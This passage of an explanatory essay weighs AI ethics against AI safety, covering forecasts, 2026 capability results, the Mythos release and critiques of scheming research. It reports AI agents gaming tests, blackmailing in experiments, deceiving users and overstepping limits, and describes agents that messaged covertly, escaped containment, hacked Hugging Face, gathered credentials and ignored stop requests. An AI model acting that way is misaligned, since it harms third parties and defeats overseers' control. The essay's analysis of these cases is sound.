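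When asked for a mechanism, safety researchers often say that a novice can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with control of the armies and power stations. Marcus is right to ask how a machine would overcome that advantage.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe would come from one overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) she contrasts that "decisive" path with an "accumulative" one. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and violations of people's rights could gradually weaken society until it collapsed under a shock it would once have survived.

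An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the power grid, the banks and the emergency services each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and a country collapses only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose connected AI systems run all three. The grid still has a 10% chance of failing, but if it fails, the banks have a 50% chance of failing, and if both fail, the emergency services also have a 50% chance of failing. The chance of collapse is now 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher.

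If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control as points on one continuum of people losing power and the ability to act for themselves.

But harms also provoke lawsuits, reforms and better safeguards, and societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues. To support the accumulative account, researchers would have to show that AI damages societies' resilience faster than people can repair it. They could start by measuring how often failures in one system spread to others. Ethics researchers may also dislike having to justify their work as a way to prevent the collapse of civilisation, because wrongly refusing someone's disability claim is unjust even if it contributes nothing to such a collapse.

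### Models and institutions together

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because the harm a system does also depends on the institutions that build and use it. They didn't think technologists alone should decide which risks count or whose values a system should follow. Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

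In the earlier example of disability claims, the safety researcher wanted an official to sign every refusal. A researcher taking this approach, known as sociotechnical safety, would also watch the official at work. If she has to sign 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each, and her signature will do little to protect claimants. People could still lose benefits they were entitled to, even if the model passed its tests and the official followed her instructions.

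Sociotechnical safety lacks an agreed scope, a weakness that led Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh to leave it out of their comparison. They suggest that calls for a sociotechnical approach may explain why safety researchers often mention ethical concerns without integrating them deeply. Studying an office that uses a model also won't reveal whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, so someone still has to examine the model itself.

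### Power as the common cause

Another view is that both fields' concerns arise because a few companies can make decisions affecting everyone with little oversight. These companies are imposing faulty products on the public if AI is a stochastic parrot, and risking people's lives if it is close to superintelligence. People who disagree about which is true could still campaign together to restrain the companies.

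AI could also make it easier to concentrate power. Rulers and employers have always needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. If machines replaced enough of them, their refusal would matter much less, and whoever controlled the machines could ignore everybody else.

People who agree that concentrated power is the cause may still need opposite remedies. Publishing a model's weights takes power away from its developer but also gives some to terrorists. An international halt would restrain the companies but require governments to have sweeping powers of inspection, the kind of expansion Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Some of the danger also doesn't come from concentrated power, since a public laboratory that answered to parliament could still train a system whose goals it misunderstood.

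Even so, this is probably the most useful of these views for building a political coalition. Audits and legal liability would restrain the companies whether their products were weak or dangerously capable, and people could support these measures without first agreeing on when superintelligence might arrive.

### Proposals for joining the fields

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the division between ethics and safety a false binary and suggest ways for individuals to avoid us-versus-them conflict. They think the same lessons apply to the quarrel between accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and people who urge caution.

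Two camps are too few to cover the positions people can hold. People can disagree about whether AI will soon surpass humans at most work, whether warnings about this mainly help companies, whether present harms should come first, and whether governments should slow development. Yes-or-no answers to these four questions can be combined in 16 ways.

However, people's answers tend to go together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that worldviews are coherent because assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another. They warn that mixing their own worldview with that of *AI 2027* may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

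In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) also want to move away from fixed camps. They compared texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky co-founded), the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR (the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google). They concluded that all three treat AI's path as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies people consider. They prefer pragmatic regulation.

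One text per group is weak evidence, and the groups' own summaries contradict the conclusion. The first institute wants international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and DAIR wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. Neither position makes sense if AI's path is inevitable.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more modestly ask the two communities to work on shared problems, without trying to merge them or reconcile their philosophies. They identify five opportunities: establishing what AI tests can prove, finding out when safeguards conflict, governing open-weight models, studying how many AI systems behave together, and bringing public oversight into the race between developers.

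Open-weight models are an example of a shared problem that needs both fields. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or changes its strategy. But anyone else can download the model too, and may be able to remove its safeguards. Safety researchers could measure how much the release would help an attacker, and ethics researchers could find out who would lose access without it. They could then compare a full release with a delayed one, or with free access through a controlled service. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that people currently argue about how much central control is justified but lack technical answers.

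The behaviour of many systems together has had even less attention. Only six papers addressed it in the part of their collection that they examined for such themes. Suppose a woman applies for ten jobs, and each employer's software has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

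If hiring software at ten employers rejects the same applicant, an ethics researcher would see someone shut out of work, while a safety researcher would see that a hidden instruction that fools one employer's software may fool all ten. Both need to know how often the systems fail together, which they can't learn by testing each one separately.

### Reasons to stay apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that closer ties could weaken independent research. Two groups that start from different assumptions are less likely to miss the same thing. A joint programme might also favour whichever method produced more papers for the money. Computational tests cost far less than experiments with people, so ethics could lose much of what it contributes.

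Either field may also borrow the other's language without changing its work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover". For example, a company might publish a bias score beside its tests for dangerous capabilities, even though no bias score would have stopped the release. An ethics researcher might add the word "existential" to a grant application without changing the planned research.

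Critics who remember Gebru's departure from Google may notice that Kasirzadeh's affiliations include Google DeepMind. That is a reason to ask who benefits when confrontation becomes less respectable, though it doesn't make her argument wrong. She and Gyevnár acknowledge that funding and lobbying, which they did not study, may be the main causes of the most hostile disputes.

Their figures give the worry a little support. Among ethics papers, 7 of the 26 that confronted AI safety discussed public oversight of AI, compared with 1 of the 21 that tried to bridge the fields. These numbers are too small to show that bridging makes researchers less critical. Among safety papers, 13 of the 38 that tried to bridge the fields discussed oversight, which doesn't fit that explanation either.

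Some disagreements shouldn't end in compromise. If one group wants to abolish a system and another wants to make it reliable, a slightly more reliable system may satisfy neither. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so they don't mistake polite language for agreement.

People can cooperate on policy without merging their fields or sharing a worldview. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, who disagree with them about almost everything AI will do. However, in their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the federal government had yet to take concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though both sides already supported all three.

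## Have safety researchers overstated what AI can do?

Disputes over AI's capabilities arise partly because "what AI can do" may refer to how systems perform in tests, what people achieve with them, or whether they would act against the people who run them. A system could do very well in tests but be little help in an office, and one that is useful in every office might never disobey an instruction. So a safety researcher might be right about the tests and still exaggerate the danger.

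### What forecasters expected

Old forecasts are a good place to start because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers became known.

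Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
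| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier score is a common way to measure how wrong a forecast was. It takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. A forecast of 50%, which favors neither outcome, would have scored 0.25, much better than either group.

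One bad score proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters were surprised on all four questions, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. However, the four questions are not independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models would affect them all.

The experts had also been more worried about extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Forecasting Research found almost no correlation between how accurate individuals had been in the short run and how much existential risk they expected, so the tournament's short-run results don't support the conclusion that the more worried participants were right.

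The experts were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting rapid progress would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on carbon removal. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

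Even prominent safety researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. By early 2022 Yudkowsky, the person critics most often call a doomer, had publicly put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, said 8%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be about 0.71, which is still bad.

Safety advocates have done worse when they named dates for superhuman AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own small team would build one between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but no such AI appeared.

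*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted progress too early, although by much less. It forecast that by the middle of that year coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published score that August was about 75%. Its authors later estimated that progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has an AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. A one-year delay would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do this winter, but it does little to support the view that the scenario was science fiction.

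Sceptics seldom give probabilities, so their predictions are harder to score. Some have made specific predictions, which have often failed quickly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly.

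### Test results in 2026

The gap between sceptical forecasts and results grew much wider in 2026, above all in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems were now too easy to show differences between the best models.

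AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder from December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. It found no sign that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of recent human ones.

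These results avoid the usual objections to benchmarks. The answers can't have leaked into the training data, because they didn't exist yet. A computer program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to rely on a company's claim that it is correct. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is a poor guide to what these systems can produce, whatever it means to a linguist.

Results in mathematics may make AI seem more capable overall than it is, because developers can train a system on millions of problems and have a computer mark every attempt. A computer can't mark attempts at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty this way, so a system could be superhuman at proofs but mediocre at those tasks.

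Outside mathematics, testers are finding it harder to know what they are measuring. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete on its own at least half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. This is a failure of construct validity. If an agent finds the answer file and copies it, a high score doesn't show that it has the skill being tested, but marking every such attempt as a failure could hide that skill. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

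So the scores are less precise than they look, which weakens any forecast that depends on extrapolating from them. But this imprecision doesn't support the claim that the systems lack the abilities, because the best evidence for those abilities now comes from problems that no tester wrote.

### What people get done with AI

Raji and colleagues wanted proof that products work outside the laboratory, which test scores can't provide. The most detailed figures on how AI is used come from AI companies measuring their own staff. They cover AI research, the use that matters most to the argument about recursive self-improvement.

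The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to its users.

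These numbers are remarkable for a technology that had trouble with ten-minute tasks a few years ago. They also show why people still do much of the work. If each success were independent, an agent with a 46% success rate would finish five such tasks in a row without help only about 2% of the time.

The figures may overstate or understate what the agents can do. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent can do. As the agents improve, researchers hand over harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is. In an earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of September 2026, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It called its measurements preliminary.

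According to that September report, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices charged to outside customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 a day. Researchers don't pay those bills themselves, so heavy use is weak evidence of value. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. People still chose what to investigate and which results to pursue.

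OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research under direction, including tasks that take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's own figures fit that description only if someone supervises the system closely.

Google DeepMind has given different impressions of how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

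Both statements could be true. If AI research gets harder every year, the laboratory might need more and more help from AI to keep up its old pace, and that help would be a major factor in gains that looked steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than the ones covered in October. The October statement is still the better evidence, because it rests on measurements and because a company gains little by announcing that its technology has not sped up its own research. *AI 2027* forecast that AI assistants would already be making the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. If DeepMind's measurements are right, that forecast was too early as well.

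The effect on the wider economy has been smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market. Most of that comes from spending on AI. Furman called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

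Predictions that AI would have transformed the economy by now were wrong, but they came more often from salespeople than from safety researchers. Slow adoption explains much of the gap between AI's progress in mathematics and its effect on GDP. People can use AI to prove theorems without new regulations or retrained staff, which wider economic use often requires.

### Two models held back

Companies have twice made headlines by refusing to release a language model because it might be dangerous, and critics often cite the first case to dismiss the second.

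In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

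GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the fear looks exaggerated. OpenAI had described the kind of harm fairly well, since people now routinely use language models for spam and impersonation, but it attributed that harm to a model too weak to cause much of it. The company had also called the staged release an experiment in caution, but its critics have good reason to say that the public heard something more alarming.

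On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Marcus added that an AI system doesn't need general intelligence to cause harm.

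Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The researchers therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

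Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews all the public evidence and distinguishes finding a weakness in software from working out how to exploit it. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that some people had considered equal to Mythos, was two or three months ahead of the trend. The comparison had confused people partly because some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

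Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a leap forward in finding weaknesses. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. The model's findings on curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, included four false alarms and one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

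Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide access would probably force people to fix software much faster. Anthropic had been right about the model's ability to exploit software flaws but may have exaggerated how much it helped in practice with finding them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, had made an alarmed video about the model within days of the announcement. Asked in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* whether people like him had overstated the danger, he answered, "I'm 50/50 on that."

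Researchers could measure the dangerous ability in Mythos, which is the important difference from GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but the company was guessing what people would do with it. A government institute watched Mythos carry out the attack, and a third party compared the results with those of other models. That is close to what Gebru asks for, except that outsiders still could not repeat the tests. Anthropic held the ability back for about two months. In June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

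No disaster followed the warning, but that does not settle whether it was justified. Defenders were repairing software in the meantime, and their repairs may have prevented some harm.

### The quest for talking apes

Whether an AI system would act against the people running it depends on its propensity (what it tends to do) as well as its capability. Until recently, most of the evidence came from laboratory studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. The most thorough criticism of those studies is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers who were all then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government safety body. It compares the studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

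The attempts to teach apes sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes. But when Terrace reviewed his recordings, he found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field then collapsed.

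Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research was making similar mistakes. They said it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human minds.

In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. In another experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. When it did, they warned that models might hide their abilities from testers, although the model may simply have been following instructions.

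The criticism about theory concerns construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure. In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its mathematics problems at all costs and to shut itself down. If it carries on with the problems, as it sometimes does, researchers describe it as resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model switched between desserts. Unless the shutdown version produces behavior that the dessert version doesn't, the experiment has measured how models handle contradictory instructions.

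Summerfield and colleagues also criticised a study in which models blackmailed an employee who stood in their way. Its designers had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. The critics wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously. They accepted that one model had tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program.

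Researchers who had run some of these experiments accepted much of the criticism, especially the need for controls when measuring how likely a behaviour is. But they replied that some experiments are meant to test a company's claim that its model never does something, and one example is enough to disprove such a claim, however contrived the situation. They also said they had openly described the blackmail scenario as artificial.

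The researchers conceded least about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without being one. The researchers answered that users mostly meet a single role, the helpful assistant, so it is useful to know what aims that role has. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes. On this point the researchers have the better case. If an actor playing a burglar breaks into a real house, the owner won't care what the actor believes. But their reply about single examples doesn't justify using those examples to argue that scheming is common, as people often have.

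Researchers later answered some of the objections. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), from the same institute as Summerfield, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory and tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examined 183,420 conversations and screenshots that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as disregarding a direct instruction or lying to a user. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times, so growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, since more use would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as well as before. Users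 can also fake screenshots. The study shows that such behaviour happens outside contrived experiments, but it doesn't establish how often.

### When agents left their test environments

In February and March 2026, METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, with the companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a pilot study of the risk that such agents might operate without permission. In a later summary, METR (2026) reported that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. METR also said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken drastic action to gain long-term power.

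The break-in at Hugging Face came a few months later, during a test for which OpenAI had turned down some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents which were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages, and that they reached the internet through OpenAI's own systems. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test. Similar behaviour had begun during training in May. One OpenAI team had noticed some of it, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not understand its significance.

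The details fit reward hacking better than rebellion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. According to their written reasoning, they carried on because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

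OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got full credit.

Experts disagreed about whether to call the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and didn't imply that the model had formed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the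 task. Hobbhahn's description is more accurate, because some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. The damage Hugging Face disclosed at the time was limited to some credentials and internal datasets.

This evidence is stronger than the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. The agents attacked a real company, and nobody had given them a story about a wicked AI to act out or told them to succeed at all costs. The evidence also supports a modest version of Bostrom's argument about power. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. They were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of a lasting aim of their own. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

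But the agents' operators had asked for skilled hacking and had lowered safeguards to see it, so we can't infer from this case how often an ordinary agent would do anything similar. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Safety researchers had long predicted that agents could break out of weak containment while pursuing an ordinary task, and many critics had considered this fanciful. The case showed that agents can do this, but not that they would hide a plan for months or try to keep people from regaining control.

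### A sceptic's claim, a year later

On 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, made an unusually clear case that the warnings had no evidence behind them. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), he wrote that the extinction argument requires sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and can't be fixed. He added that nobody had observed any of the three, sixty years after Good described his feedback loop. A year later, his claim has held up better for some of the three than for others.

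His position on self-improvement was reasonable, and in the strict sense it still is, because no AI system has gone on improving itself without people choosing the direction. But he also argued, on weak evidence, that AI progress was running into diminishing returns. He pointed out that annual gains on MMLU had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. The best models were close to the maximum score by then, and a score of 90% can't rise by another 16 points. On FrontierMath, where there was still room to improve, scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% in the fourteen months after July 2025. And although people still direct AI research, agents now do a share of it that would have been hard to imagine when he wrote.

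El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness looks worse. The agents in the July incident divided up work, asked each other for help and reasoned about how a grader would judge them. He could argue that this was a clumsy imitation of strategy, and in places it was. But if this behaviour doesn't disprove his description of current models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts", it is hard to see what would.

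Nobody has observed lethal, unfixable misalignment, and this is the least informative of the three. The warnings are meant to prevent that disaster, so both sides would expect it not to have happened yet. El Louadi thought that so long an absence should make people more sceptical. That would be a good argument if systems capable of causing the disaster had existed for sixty years, but for most of that time the best AI could not hold a conversation.

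## Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Whom the warnings serve depends partly on whether the speakers believe them and partly on what the speakers' employers gain from them, so evidence about what AI can do doesn't settle the question.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views within five days. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move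 faster if they stopped. He said he was leaving the industry.

Coxon expected people to call this publicity and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". Within hours, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him up. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

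*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted that some sceptics saw such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. She also repeated a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most.

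Marcus pointed out that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A short stay at Anthropic would limit what Coxon knew about the company, but it wouldn't make his warning an advertisement.

### What each version of the charge predicts

Critics who say the warnings serve the companies may mean different things. Each version of the claim predicts something about how companies, customers or investors behave.

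| Version of the charge | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising: danger makes the product look powerful | Customers or investors spend more after a warning. If the advertising is deliberate, executives sound more alarmed in public than in private | Warnings put buyers off, or executives are more frightened in private |
| Regulatory capture: danger leads to rules that favour large firms | The firms that warn support binding rules that small rivals can't afford | Those firms oppose binding rules, or the rules exempt small rivals |
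| Licence to build: danger makes it urgent for careful people to get there first | The firms that warn keep building, and will slow down only if others do | A firm gives up its lead on its own |

### Do the speakers believe it?

The fullest defence of those giving the warnings is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027* and has been a leading figure in the rationalist movement, which played a large part in founding the field of AI safety.

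For Amodei, Alexander cites the record of a meeting on 27 October 2013 with Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He can't have been promoting a company he would co-found eight years later. But the meeting was about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute. The record is good evidence that Amodei took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that he was already giving "the exact same warnings", as Alexander claims.

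Alexander's evidence from 2017 is closer to what Amodei says now. While working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Amodei's recent call for companies to slow down together therefore has a long history, although some of his colleagues at OpenAI already had commercial ambitions at the time.

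Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The timing fits Alexander's argument. An early warning can't have been an advertisement for a product that didn't exist, but it could still have helped to justify building one. Seymour observes in Jacobin that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind.

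Some people have also risked losing money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers often toned down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Deliberate advertising would produce the opposite pattern, with more alarm in public than in private. Coxon's report is one man's account of private conversations, but Hubinger's post supports it.

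Like Seymour, the political communication scholar David Karpf accepts that the insiders' fear is real. But in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that this doesn't mean anybody else should believe them. He adds that practically the whole AI safety community is also part of the rationalist community. People who share friends, employers and reading lists can sincerely make the same mistakes, so it matters what researchers outside that circle think.

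### What other researchers think

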